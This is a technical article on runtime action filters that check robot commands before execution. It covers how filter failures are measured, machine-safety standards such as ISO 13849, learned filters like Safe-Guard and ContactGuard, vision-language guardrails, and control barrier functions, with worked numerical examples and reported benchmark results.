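# Runtime Action Filters as Safety Guards for Robots and Other Embodied AI Systems

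## What a runtime action filter does and how its failures are counted

A runtime action filter checks a robot's movement commands before the robot carries them out, and passes, changes or blocks each one. It sits between the equipment that drives the motors and the policy, which is the program that turns camera images, joint readings and instructions into commands. The same arrangement can be used in robot arms, mobile robots, drones and other embodied AI systems, which are AI systems that act on the world through a machine.

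Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly to robot commands. World-action models are similar, but also generate video of the results they predict for their commands. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *WAtcher* that mainstream world-action models execute everything they generate without a check. The demonstrations used to train them rarely contain collisions, slips or dropped objects, and the training never scores risk. A filter is one remedy, but engineers disagree about whether it can keep the risk of injury below a stated level, especially if the filter was itself learned from data.

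### From the policy to the moving arm

Suppose a robot arm on a workbench has been told to put a mug on a shelf while a person works at the same bench. The policy reads the cameras and joint angles and returns an action chunk, which is a short sequence of commands. In Shan and colleagues' system, a chunk holds 16 commands and covers about a second. In this example, the ninth command would swing the wrist through the spot where the person has just put a hand.

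The filter receives the chunk first and has little time to process it. Safe-Guard, the learned filter in *WAtcher*, adds 32 milliseconds to the 92 that the policy takes for each decision. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that its filter, which computes corrections from the positions of obstacles, takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds between commands.

A designer also has to choose whether the filter checks each command separately or a whole chunk of commands at once. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) argues for chunks, because a filter that corrects every command separately can overreact to small disturbances and make the arm jitter. However, a chunk's verdict can become outdated while the arm is still executing the chunk. Safe-Guard's verdict covers all 16 commands in simulation and 8 on a real arm, so if a hand enters the workspace just after the check, the arm continues with commands that the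 filter approved for an empty bench. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a partial fix in which each chunk has an expiry time and the system withholds an expired chunk unless it passes a new check.

A command that passes the filter goes to the motion controller, which works out the path between the targets and the speed and torque that each joint needs. The controller can also limit speed and reach, regardless of what the policy proposed. The motor drive, the power electronics that feed current to the motor, comes next. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a handbook from the German statutory accident insurers, lists the protective functions that a drive can contain. "Safe torque off" removes the energy that could turn the motor. "Safe stop 1" brakes the motor before removing that energy. Other functions cap speed, torque or position. An interlock on a gate, a light curtain or an emergency-stop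 button can trigger these functions without involving the policy.

So the ninth command might pass the filter and the motion controller and still be stopped at the drive because somebody opened a gate. An open bench has no gate, so the drive can only compare the joint speed with a limit, and that speed may be ordinary.

The introduction to the machine-control standard ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) allows protective parts to be separate from the machine's control system or an integral part of it. An independent safety circuit is the separate kind, with its own safety-rated sensors, logic and power switching, and it can stop the machine without the main controller. It usually does this by cutting off energy. *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2026), a draft of the standard's second part, lists this among the basic safety principles, except where losing energy itself creates a hazard, as when a clamp lets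 go of a workpiece. The same exception applies to a gripper that holds something heavy or sharp.

### The filter as a function

A runtime action filter is a function F(*a*, *s*, *C*) of the proposed action *a*, the estimated state *s* of the robot and its surroundings, and the constraints *C* in force, such as joint limits, forbidden zones and minimum distances. Each constraint is a number c(*a*, *s*) that is zero or less when the action satisfies it. The filter has four possible results: pass, modify, block, or fallback, in which the robot does something else, such as braking, holding still or retreating. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) gives a similar definition but adds an input, evidence about the health of the sensors and the reliability of the state estimate, and a fifth result, referral to a human.

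The commonest form of "modify" is projection. Let A_safe(*s*) be the set of actions that satisfy every constraint in state *s*. The robot executes

ã = the action *a′* in A_safe(*s*) for which the distance ‖*a′* − *a*‖ is smallest.

If the proposed action is already in the set, the filter leaves it unchanged (ã = *a*). Control barrier functions are one way to write the constraints so that the robot stays inside a safe region over time.

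A case with numbers comes from Or. A warehouse robot drives down an aisle at v = 1.2 metres per second. Its sensing and control take τ = 0.25 seconds to react, it can brake at b = 1.6 metres per second squared, and its designer wants a margin of 0.2 metres. The stopping distance is

d = vτ + v²/(2b) + 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres.

If a pallet blocks part of the view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the filter must not pass the command. It could either block the command or project it. The same formula gives about 1.04 metres per second as the highest speed allowed with 0.8 metres of clear floor, so a projecting filter would slow the robot by about 13 percent and let it continue.

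Projection is attractive because it interferes little with the task, but the nearest permitted action is not always the safest. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares corrections that stay close to the policy's proposed action with a plain retreat. The small corrections left considerably more residual hazard and brought no measurable gain in task success, because they can keep the load hovering at the edge of the forbidden region. A filter can instead use replacement, which discards the proposed action and substitutes one from a separate safe policy. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests replacement against a hybrid that samples several safe actions and takes the one nearest to the proposed action.

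All these designs have the same three parts, which *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) names as a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that decides when the fallback applies. In a learned filter, the monitor is a trained network. Safe-Guard's network gives a risk score between 0 and 1 to each command in the chunk and to the chunk as a whole, then keeps the highest. If that score reaches a set threshold, the arm backs away and the policy has to propose again. On the workbench, a high score for the ninth command alone would hold back all sixteen.

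The function takes *s*, the estimated state. The true state is not available to it.

### A blocked command is not a prevented injury

In machine safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a robot's moving arm or a knife in its gripper. Exposure means a person is within reach of the hazard, and contact means it touches them. Whether contact causes injury depends on the force, the part of the body and the shape of the object that strikes it. The risk estimate that DGUV describes follows the same chain, combining the severity of the possible harm with the exposure of people, the probability of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. That last factor depends heavily on speed. ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry association, gives example values from a draft of ISO 13849-1. A person has a sufficient chance to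 get clear at speeds up to 250 millimetres per second, and none above 1,000.

A filter mainly affects one link, the probability of a hazardous event. Blocking the ninth command may prevent a bruise or a broken finger if the hand is there, but if the bench is empty, it prevents damage to the mug at most. A hazardous command that the filter misses also injures nobody if the person steps back in time.

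Published results mostly count events near the start of this chain. Shan and colleagues label a stretch of motion as risky if the robot or its load makes unintended contact with the table, another object or the robot itself, if an object drops, if the motion exceeds a limit, or if a knife touches a person's hand. Because each label is either yes or no, a gripper scraping the table counts as much as a knife touching a hand, so a lower total is better evidence of less breakage than of fewer injuries.

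### Misses and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a filter separates hazardous commands from safe ones. The miss rate is the share of hazardous commands it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe commands it blocks or changes. The invented counts below are for a robot whose policy proposes 10,000 commands, 100 of them hazardous.

| | Filter refuses | Filter passes | Total |
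|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous commands | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Safe commands | 792 | 9,108 | 9,900 |
| Total | 884 | 9,116 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 8 out of 100, or 8 percent. The false-alarm rate is 792 out of 9,900, also 8 percent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazardous commands the filter refuses and the share of safe commands it passes, is 92 percent. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a filter that passed every one of these commands would score 99 percent, while its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

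The error rates in the invented table are close to Safe-Guard's measured rates. On a test set of 1,352 stretches of motion that no detector had seen before, Safe-Guard missed 7.5 percent of the hazards and raised false alarms on 8.1 percent of the safe cases. But 613 of the cases, nearly half, were hazardous, so about nine in ten refusals were correct. In the invented table, where hazards are much rarer, only 92 of 884 refusals are correct, roughly one in ten. Balanced accuracy does not reflect this difference because it is designed not to depend on how common hazards are, but an operator would soon notice the unnecessary stops.

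Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also interrupts more safe work. A filter that refuses every command never misses a hazard, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate. If a filter modifies commands, moving a safe one by a millimetre counts as a false alarm under the definition above, so anyone reporting the false-alarm rate has to say how large a change counts.

Uncertainty in the labels also limits how precisely a filter's failures can be measured. Shan and colleagues had two annotators check 300 random cases without seeing the labels, and the annotators agreed with the labels on 95.7 percent. The disagreement of about 4 percent is more than half the miss rate under study, so differences of a percentage point or two between filters tested this way deserve little weight.

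### Safety functions and failures per hour

Machine builders instead count failures per safety function, a function of a machine whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury. A typical safety function is stopping the drive when the guard door opens, which covers the whole chain from the door switch through the logic to the drive. Its reliability is measured by the PFH, the average frequency per hour of dangerous failures, which are failures that leave the function unable to protect. The PFH of the chain is the sum of the PFHs of its parts, so it depends on which parts the function is defined to include. DGUV gives the example of a door that halts five drives when only two of them can endanger the person who opens it. Counting all five may push the sum above what the application allows, so DGUV recommends defining the function around the drives that matter to that person's safety.

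ISO 13849-1 sorts safety functions into five performance levels (PL), from a to e. A parallel family of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission uses safety integrity levels (SIL), three of which apply to machinery. The two scales correspond as follows.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
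| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

PL d thus covers rates from one dangerous failure in ten million hours to one in a million hours. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous operation. These figures come from DGUV's handbook on the 2015 edition, which the 2023 edition has since replaced. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the new edition calls the PFH a frequency instead of a probability, with no technical change. ZVEI gives the same ranges, except that its PL e has no lower limit.

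The designer determines the required level by assessing whether the likely injury is irreversible, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. A paper-cutting guillotine requires PL e because it can amputate, the operator's hands go under it more often than once every 15 minutes, and there is virtually no chance of evasion. A low PFH is not enough to meet a level. The standard also sets requirements for software, behaviour under faults and protection against design errors, none of which can be reduced to a failure rate.

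A miss rate of 8 percent is the share of hazardous commands that the filter misses, while a PFH of 10⁻⁷ is a frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Comparing them requires knowing how often the policy proposes hazardous commands. The two figures also describe different kinds of failure.

### Broken parts, faulty designs and wrong judgements

A random hardware fault occurs when a part breaks, such as when a relay contact welds shut, a wire snaps or a memory chip fails. Engineers can estimate how often these faults occur from component data, and they use those estimates to calculate the PFH. The standard defences are a second channel that can still stop the machine when the first has failed, and automatic tests that find the broken part before it is needed.

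Design faults, which the standards call systematic, are present from the start. DGUV lists wrong dimensioning, software errors and logic errors, and attributes a large proportion of these faults to software. A second channel running the same program contains the same error. Developers guard against design faults through written specifications, reviews, tests and control over changes.

The remaining kind of failure, which Or calls a silent failure, occurs when every part works as its makers intended and the verdict is still wrong. In the warehouse example, an out-of-date map or a pallet hidden from view makes the aisle appear clear, so the policy proposes a shortcut. A check on the instruction finds nothing wrong with "move to the target pallet", and the low-level controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid. The robot drives on, and no alarm sounds because nothing has broken.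 Or's definition is stricter than a miss rate because it counts every command that the filter passed although the true state ruled it out, and also every command that it passed on insufficient evidence, even if the aisle happened to be empty.

Wrong judgements are hard to review as design faults, even though a network that misreads a scene today would have misread it when its training ended. Reviewers find design faults by comparing the design with a specification, and nobody can write a complete specification for "recognise every hand on the bench". A learned filter is open to all three kinds of failure: its processor can fail, its code can contain a timing error, and its network can mistake a sleeve for a cloth. A very low PFH for the computer it runs on covers only the first kind.

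### Four positions

Supporters of learned filters argue that a model trained on examples is the practical way to catch hazards that have no ready equation, such as a mug working loose in a gripper or a knife pointed at someone's hand. Supporters of computed filters, which derive the permitted commands from equations of the robot's motion and stated limits, want a bound that holds for every command, including those that no data set contains. *Physical AI* says this requires fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the robot can perform, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. People with a more conservative view leave protection against injury to interlocks and independent safety circuits, whose failure rates engineers know how to calculate, and give a filter no credit in the safety case. Others combine layers. In Or's version, a command goes through only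 if seven separate checks all succeed, from the meaning of the instruction to the audit record.

Much of the disagreement is about how small a miss rate testing can demonstrate, and whether a second safeguard tends to fail in the same scenes as the first. The rest is about what the robot does after the filter refuses a command, whether commands can bypass the filter and reach the motors, and what proof a certifier could accept for a component that nobody can fully specify.

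## The case for filters learned from data

Limits on joint angle, speed and distance restrict where a robot may go and how fast, but not whether the mug in its gripper is about to slip. The arm on the workbench could respect every such limit while carrying the mug over the person's hand, and still drop it because the fingers closed too near the rim. Supporters of learned filters expect many injuries to start this way, or with a knife turning towards a hand. An engineer could in principle write equations for a slip, but the equations would need the friction, the weight and the exact grip, which cameras do not measure. A network can instead learn what the moments before a slip look like. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes other hazards that no fixed distance captures, such as toppling one object by pushing another, or setting something heavy on a fragile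 surface.

The best evidence for this comes from 400 simulated trials in which Shan and colleagues compared Safe-Guard with a geometric safety layer. The geometric layer checked joint limits and compared the arm's path with the exact shape and position of every object, which no real robot knows. Without any filter, the first failure was an unintended contact in 52 trials and a lost grip or support in 56. The geometric layer reduced these to 11 and 49, while a version of Safe-Guard that refused about as many chunks reduced them to 14 and 25. The trials show that geometric checks miss many losses of grip or support, but the scenes held blocks and mugs and no people, so they don't show how often such failures would injure anyone.

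Engineers have built learned filters in three main ways, which differ in how far ahead they look and in what they need to predict.

### A critic that scores a state and an action

A safety critic is a network that takes the current state *s* and a proposed action *a* and returns one number, Q(*s*, *a*), for how safe the rest of the motion will be if it begins with that action. Critics in ordinary reinforcement learning add up rewards over time. A safety critic keeps the lowest value instead, because many good moments do not make up for one bad one. If the safety margin over the next four steps is 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, the average is a comfortable 0.3, but the minimum is −0.2 and the filter refuses the action. During training, the critic learns to satisfy

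Q(*s*, *a*) = min( h(*s*, *a*), γ Q(*s′*, *a′*) ),

where h is the margin at this moment, *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives distant events less weight.

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) built such a critic for an arm that picks up sweets. Its margin h combines three scores: whether the object is in the camera's view, whether the scene resembles the training demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network changes the weights of these scores during the task, because the gripper blocks the camera's view of the object during the grasp. To collect failures without breaking anything, Ahmed and Begum made a digital copy of the workspace from 100 photographs and ran about 500 disturbed attempts per task in it, about 40 percent of which failed. When Q falls below zero on the real robot, the filter shifts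 the action in small steps to raise Q, and halts if ten steps are not enough.

When objects were moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees, the unfiltered policy succeeded in 20 to 25 percent of real attempts. With the filter, it succeeded in all 50 attempts at each of two tasks. The unfiltered figure is approximate at best, because a quarter of 50 is not a whole number. On held-out data, the critic rated 0.84 percent of unsafe cases as safe, while Safe-Guard misses 7.5 percent. The two figures measure different things, because "unsafe" in *TAIL-Safe* means that the policy is going to fail at its task, and no part of the score concerns people. The digital copy also simulated contact too favourably, and it had predicted success in 8 percent of the real grasp failures.

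Critics also differ in which policy they expect to act next. Ahmed and Begum's Q scores an action as if the existing policy will continue afterwards. The critic in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* scores it as if a second policy, trained only to stay safe, will take over. This approach comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states from which no sequence of actions can avoid failure. Such a filter can let the robot come closer to failure, because it blocks an action only when the second policy seems unlikely to keep the robot safe afterwards, but it then depends on that policy to do so. In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) use a filter that passes an action at low risk, corrects it slightly at moderate risk, and hands over to a recovery policy at high risk. They report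 fewer collisions in all their task suites, and found that correction and recovery worked best together.

### A filter inside a learned world model

A safety critic needs experience of spills to learn which actions cause them, and a world model can simulate that experience. A world model is a network that compresses each camera image into a latent, a list of numbers representing the scene, and predicts how the latent will change under a given action. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy describe such a filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). The engineer first trains the world model on recorded robot motion. A classifier trained on labelled examples then marks the latents that count as failure, which can be anything visible in an image. The critic learns from motions that the world model predicts, so the robot does not have to perform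 them. At run time, the filter encodes the current image, scores the proposed action, and switches to a backup policy if the score is too low.

Errors in the world model carry over to the critic. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes measuring these errors during operation by comparing each predicted latent with the one produced from the next image. The filter then scores a range of latents around the current one, using a wider range after large errors, and acts on the worst score. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that these filters also use a single best-guess prediction, both in training and at run time, so they can fail in tasks where the same push may have several outcomes.

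The encoder can also discard information the filter needs. It learns to keep whatever helps predict the next latent, and an obstacle in the corner of the image may not help much. If a safe scene and a hazardous one end up with the same latent, every filter that uses this latent classifies both the same way. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, worked out how this loss of information affects filters.

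The starting point is conformal calibration, a standard way to set the threshold. The engineer runs the filter on *n* hazards kept out of training, sorts their risk scores from low to high, and sets the threshold at the score in position δ(*n* + 1), rounded down. With 199 hazards and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new hazard then has at most a 5 percent probability of scoring below the threshold, provided that it comes from the same distribution as the 199. This guarantee holds for any latent and any score, though a poor score causes more false alarms.

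To measure how many, Mootz and colleagues sort recorded motions into cells of similar latents and actions. They call the share of safe motions whose cell also contains a hazard the overlap. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 safe motions share a cell with a hazard. A filter that gives one verdict per cell must refuse all 150 to avoid accepting any recorded hazard, so its false-alarm rate on these data is at least 15 percent. A filter that distinguishes motions within a cell may do better, but it cannot separate two scenes with identical latents.

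They then compared three ways to use the safety labels in a simulated task where a planner steers a ball past a block. The labels trained either a classifier on top of the finished world model, the world model itself, or a second encoder used only for safety. At the same bound on misses, the second encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals, but it cannot recover anything the camera did not record.

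### A risk head that judges a predicted outcome

Action chunks allow a simpler design. The filter predicts what the scene will look like at the end of the proposed chunk, and a small classifier, called a risk head, evaluates that prediction. The filter does not estimate the long-run future.

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) applies a learned filter to grasping. Half a second before the gripper is due to close, a world model takes three camera views and the planned commands and predicts the latent representation for half a second after closing. A logistic regression, which is a simple classifier, converts that prediction into a probability of failure, and the robot aborts if the probability is above a threshold. The check takes 22 milliseconds. The world model learns from unlabelled recordings, so only the classifier needs labelled data, about 250 grasps per task.

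To check whether each abort was right, the researchers had the robot pause with its gripper open and then finish the grasp anyway. In 50 attempts to grasp a cup, the filter flagged 22 of 25 failing grasps and 2 of 25 good ones. With a box, it flagged every failure and a quarter of the good grasps. With a towel, whose contact with the gripper is hard to see, it caught only 76 percent of failures. When the researchers kept the images from a successful attempt but substituted the commands from a failed one, the predicted risk usually rose, so the filter was responding to the planned motion as well as the scene.

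In WAtcher, Safe-Guard takes its predictions from the policy it supervises, a world-action model that already contains a video model. Shan and colleagues hold the proposed chunk fixed, use the video model to predict the final frame from each of three cameras, and feed these frames to Safe-Guard along with the current views, the robot's state and every command in the chunk. The prediction accounts for 29 of the 32 milliseconds the check adds. Safe-Guard has 1.7 million parameters, compared with about a billion in the policy. Sharing the video model saves training and running a second one, but a hazard the shared model cannot predict may get past both the policy and the filter.

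Shan and colleagues used separate data to choose the risk threshold, which was 0.35 for the version in the main comparisons and 0.40 for an earlier one. When the risk score reaches the threshold, the simulated arm keeps its grip and moves back towards the start of the last approved chunk. It uses at most 16 commands, each of which moves a joint by no more than 0.02 radians (about one degree). Three refusals in a row stop the robot. With the earlier version, lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.30 raised the share of refused chunks from 3.1 to 9.8 percent and cut hazardous trials from 12.5 to 5.6 percent.

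### Labels from recorded accidents

Shan and colleagues staged the accidents used to train Safe-Guard. They altered chunks of expert motion from two simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, and from a real UR7e arm. Some altered chunks pushed too far into an object or aimed below the table top. Others loosened the grip in mid-carry, opened the gripper early, or steered a knife towards a person's hand. They then executed each altered chunk and labelled it by what physically happened, so neither the alteration nor a failed task counted as a hazard in itself.

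Running every chunk takes a lot of resources, but the label depends on the scene. In a side experiment, the arm ran two fixed command sequences in four scenes, with 20 arrangements of objects in each. It made contact in 79 of the 160 runs, so labels based on the commands alone could not have been right for every run.

The simulator uses strict rules to identify hazards. An unintended contact counts if its impulse exceeds 0.005 newton-seconds within one 4-millisecond step, which means an average force above 1.25 newtons, about the weight of a small apple. A drop counts if an object falls more than 3 centimetres within half a second of leaving the gripper. A joint within 2 degrees of its limit also counts, as does a sharp object within 5 centimetres of a model animal. These rules left 6.8 percent of cases unclear, mostly grazing contacts and slow slips. GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose model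 from OpenAI, reviewed the unclear cases, and the researchers removed the ones it could not settle.

The result is 25,434 labelled windows, each with one scene and one proposed chunk. All but 618 come from RoboTwin, and 258 come from the real arm, where a person checked every label. Of the 7,392 risky windows, 3,282 concern unintended contacts and 3,270 concern losses of support. Only 126, less than 2 percent of the risky training and validation data, involve a sharp object near a hand or an animal. This group includes the most vivid example in the case for learned filters, the knife moving towards a hand, and Shan and colleagues call their results for the group preliminary.

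### Safe-Guard against other detectors

Shan and colleagues trained several rival detectors on the same windows and tested them on the 1,352 new ones described earlier. SAFE predicts task failure from the policy's internal activity. FAIL-Detect learns only from successful motion and flags whatever looks unfamiliar. The two Qwen models are general vision-language models that the researchers fine-tuned for this task. The "style" entries are the researchers' own versions of published designs, so a low score may partly reflect the adaptation.

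| Detector | Hazards caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy, unseen tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect-style | 39.2 | 10.8 | 63.8 | 56.7 |
| Geometric collision check | 48.3 | 3.9 | 72.2 | not tested |
| SAFE-style | 78.6 | 15.3 | 81.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 82.1 | 13.0 | 84.4 | 69.2 |
| ContactGuard-style | 86.1 | 10.7 | 87.9 | 70.8 |
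| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 88.3 | 9.3 | 89.4 | 73.7 |
| Safe-Guard | 92.5 | 8.1 | 92.1 | 75.9 |

(For the learned detectors, balanced accuracy is an average over three training runs, and the other two rates come from one selected run.)

A test by Zheng and colleagues gives some outside support for FAIL-Detect's low score. On box grasps, FAIL-Detect ranked failures and successes worse than chance. Unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of failure, since an unfamiliar motion may be harmless and a familiar-looking one can end in a dropped box. The geometric check has the fewest false alarms in the table but misses half the hazards, for the reason given at the start. On a separate validation set, its balanced accuracy was 90.2 percent for contacts but 51.3 percent, little better than chance, for losses of support.

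The predicted frames help most with losses of support, where geometry helps least. On the same validation set, they raised Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy by 7.9 points for losses of support and 2.6 points for contacts, compared with a version that had only the current views.

The main weakness of the case is in the table's last column, which covers four tasks that were absent from the detectors' training. Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy falls from 92.1 to 75.9 percent on these tasks. The higher figure comes from 1,352 test windows that had new scenes but came from the same generator as the training data, so it measures performance on familiar work. Shan and colleagues also removed one type of hazard at a time from the training data and tested on the missing type. Safe-Guard caught 61.3 percent of these hazards on average, ranging from 44 percent for gradual slips to 78 percent for collisions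 with the table. The result for slips is a problem for the case, which starts from them. The filter can learn to recognise slips, but it seems to need examples of each kind.

General-purpose AI models did worse than Safe-Guard in a test by Shan and colleagues, although they might be expected to cope better with unfamiliar situations. Ten of these models answered 300 questions without being given any training examples. Each question included camera views, the robot's state and a proposed chunk of actions. Safe-Guard had a balanced accuracy of 94.2 percent, compared with 73.0 percent for GPT-6.1-Sol, the best general model, 72.5 percent for GPT-6-Astra and 63.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. On questions about a knife near a hand, seven of the ten general models flagged nearly every cut, whether or not the hand was in the way.

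These models had less information, however. Given the predicted frames, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and a few examples, GPT-6-Astra rose to 81.0 percent. With the same inputs, it scored 74.4 percent on 200 windows from the unseen tasks, against 77.0 for the earlier version of Safe-Guard. GPT-6-Astra caught more of the hazards in those windows, 43 of 57 against 36, but raised three times as many false alarms. Safe-Guard therefore loses most of its lead outside its training tasks, but it remains faster. The general models took a median of 21 to 48 seconds per answer with these inputs, which is too slow to check a one-second chunk.

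### Hazards in closed loop and on a real arm

A detector that scores well on stored examples may still prevent little damage when a robot is moving. The robot retreats after every refusal, so frequent refusals give it less opportunity to do damage even if the filter refuses the wrong chunks. Shan and colleagues therefore included a control that refused chunks at random, as often as Safe-Guard did. In uncluttered simulated scenes, random refusals lowered the share of hazardous trials from 21.3 to 18.8 percent, and Safe-Guard lowered it to 6.3 percent. With a perfect detector, which was given each chunk's outcome in advance, 2.5 percent of trials were still hazardous because some objects topple only after an approved chunk has ended.

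In the larger run of 400 trials, the Safe-Guard version from the table cut hazardous trials from 27.0 to 10.8 percent. The ContactGuard-style filter refused about as many chunks but only cut hazardous trials to 15.3 percent. Task success was 81.3 percent with Safe-Guard and 78.5 percent without it. About four in five of Safe-Guard's refusals were false alarms, but these did little harm because a short retreat barely disrupts these tasks. On the four unseen tasks, Safe-Guard caught 61.5 percent of the hazardous chunks, and hazardous trials fell from 29.8 to 17.3 percent.

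The researchers adapted Safe-Guard to the real arm using the 258 human-checked windows and staged three hazards: a bottle in the arm's path, a cup near the table's edge, and an approach lowered by 3 centimetres so that the fingers would hit the table. Two observers who did not know which filter was running counted the accidents. There were 43 accidents in 60 runs without a filter, 19 with a collision check using a depth camera, 11 with the ContactGuard-style filter, and 6 with Safe-Guard. In 60 control runs without the hazard, Safe-Guard raised 3 false alarms.

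This is a large effect, and the blind counting makes it more credible. But the staged hazards were toppled objects and contact with a table, in scenarios similar to the adaptation data. The result also depended heavily on the 258 real windows. Without them, 25 accidents still occurred under Safe-Guard, and 23 occurred under a version trained on the real windows alone. A user with a new robot would probably have to stage and label some accidents before relying on the filter.

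### Constraints stated in words

A filter would need less retraining for new hazards if a user could tell it what to avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests this in simulation. The critic receives camera images and an instruction such as "avoid the wine bottle", both encoded by the vision-language part of π0.5, an existing robot policy. One network can then score the same motion differently depending on the instruction.

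The filter does respond to the words of the instruction. In a task where the arm has to move a block past other objects, it touched the object named in the instruction in 26 percent of runs when the policy steered towards it, compared with 74 percent for an unnamed object. But the filter protected much less well than Safe-Guard. In the main test of that task, it cut collisions with forbidden objects from 76 to 46 percent of runs, while task success fell from 100 to 40 percent. In a table-wiping task, collisions fell from 84 to 72 percent, and the share of dirt wiped fell from 62 to about 6 percent. Poor vision explains only part of this. Even with the exact position of every object as input, the collision rate in the block-moving task was still 46 percent.

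Collisions were more frequent when the instruction named an object absent from training, such as a moka pot. They rose from 26 to 52 percent in the block-moving task and from 38 to 56 percent in wiping. Performance carried over better to new colours. In a task where the arm had to grasp coloured blocks in a given order, it kept to the order in 82 percent of runs with three blocks in new colours, about the same as with familiar ones. With four blocks, the figure fell from 64 percent with familiar colours to 44 percent with new ones. All these tests changed the object or colour within a familiar kind of instruction, so they do not show that a filter trained to avoid objects can also follow an instruction such as "do not spill".

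Training such a critic also requires a way to decide whether a given scene violates the sentence. For spills or unstable stacks, a vision-language model is the obvious candidate, so the same study tested eleven of them on 500 images, half of which showed a violation. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4 percent of the violations, while two models labelled every scene safe. The experiments above therefore used distances from the simulator to define failure, which limits them to constraints that a formula can already express.

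### Guardrails built on vision-language models

Vision-language models do better at the next level up, where an agent plans in steps such as "pick up the fork" or "turn on the microwave". Hazards at this level often come from how a step combines with other steps or with the state of the kitchen. Turning on a microwave is harmless unless there is a fork inside, and turning on a stove is harmless as long as someone turns it off afterward.

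*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guardrail for such agents. Before each step, a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) lists the visible objects and their properties and retrieves the three most similar cases from a memory of earlier situations. It then writes a short logical test, such as that the held object must not be a knife. An ordinary program runs the test and blocks the step if the test fails. For hazards that develop over time, the model derives rules from the instruction at the start, such as turning the stove off within two steps of turning it on. If the agent breaks a rule, the guardrail inserts the missing step into the plan.

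In a simulated household, agents carried out 84 percent of hazardous instructions without protection and about 5 percent with RoboSafe. Their success on safe tasks fell from 96 to 89 percent. ThinkSafe, an earlier guardrail that also uses a model to judge each step, let through only about 8 percent of the hazardous instructions, but success on safe tasks dropped to 24 percent. Hazards that unfold over time remained difficult: RoboSafe raised the share of safe plans from 10 to 37 percent, so most plans for those tasks were still unsafe or incomplete. The test on a physical arm consisted of two demonstrations, in which RoboSafe stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block on a figure lying down.

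*EMBGUARD* trains a dedicated model for the same job on 17,000 image-action pairs, and the model also explains each risk in words. Both systems judge a planned action and leave its execution to the robot's controller. They could block a plan to carry a knife past a person, a risk Safe-Guard might never have learned to recognise, but after approving "put the mug on the shelf", they could not intervene if the mug began to slip.

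## The case for filters computed from a model of the robot

Safe-Guard caught only about three in five hazards of a type that Shan and colleagues had left out of its training data. Control theorists, who study the mathematics of controlling machines, argue that a filter against collisions does not need to learn from examples. If engineers know how a robot moves, what its motors can do and where the obstacles are, they can calculate which commands keep it within a set of safe states, and prove that it will never leave that set. The proof does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds even if the policy is badly trained, confused by a shadow or under an attacker's control.

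### A speed limit that falls with the gap

Suppose a robot's hand is moving towards a person who is standing still, and the designer wants the gap *d* between them never to fall below 0.2 metres. The safety margin is then h = *d* − 0.2. A filter that acted only when h reached zero would act too late, because the arm might be moving too fast to stop. A control barrier function is a margin that the filter also keeps from shrinking too quickly:

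dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α, the gain, is a positive number that the designer chooses. If the robot's hand approaches at speed *v*, the margin shrinks at the same speed, so dh/dt = −*v* and the condition becomes

*v* ≤ α(*d* − 0.2).

With a gap of 0.5 metres and a gain of 2 per second, the speed limit is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 metres per second. The limit falls to 0.2 metres per second at a gap of 0.3 metres, and to zero at 0.2 metres. If the policy commands 1 metre per second at the 0.5-metre gap, the filter reduces the speed to 0.6 metres per second, but it leaves a command of 0.5 metres per second unchanged.

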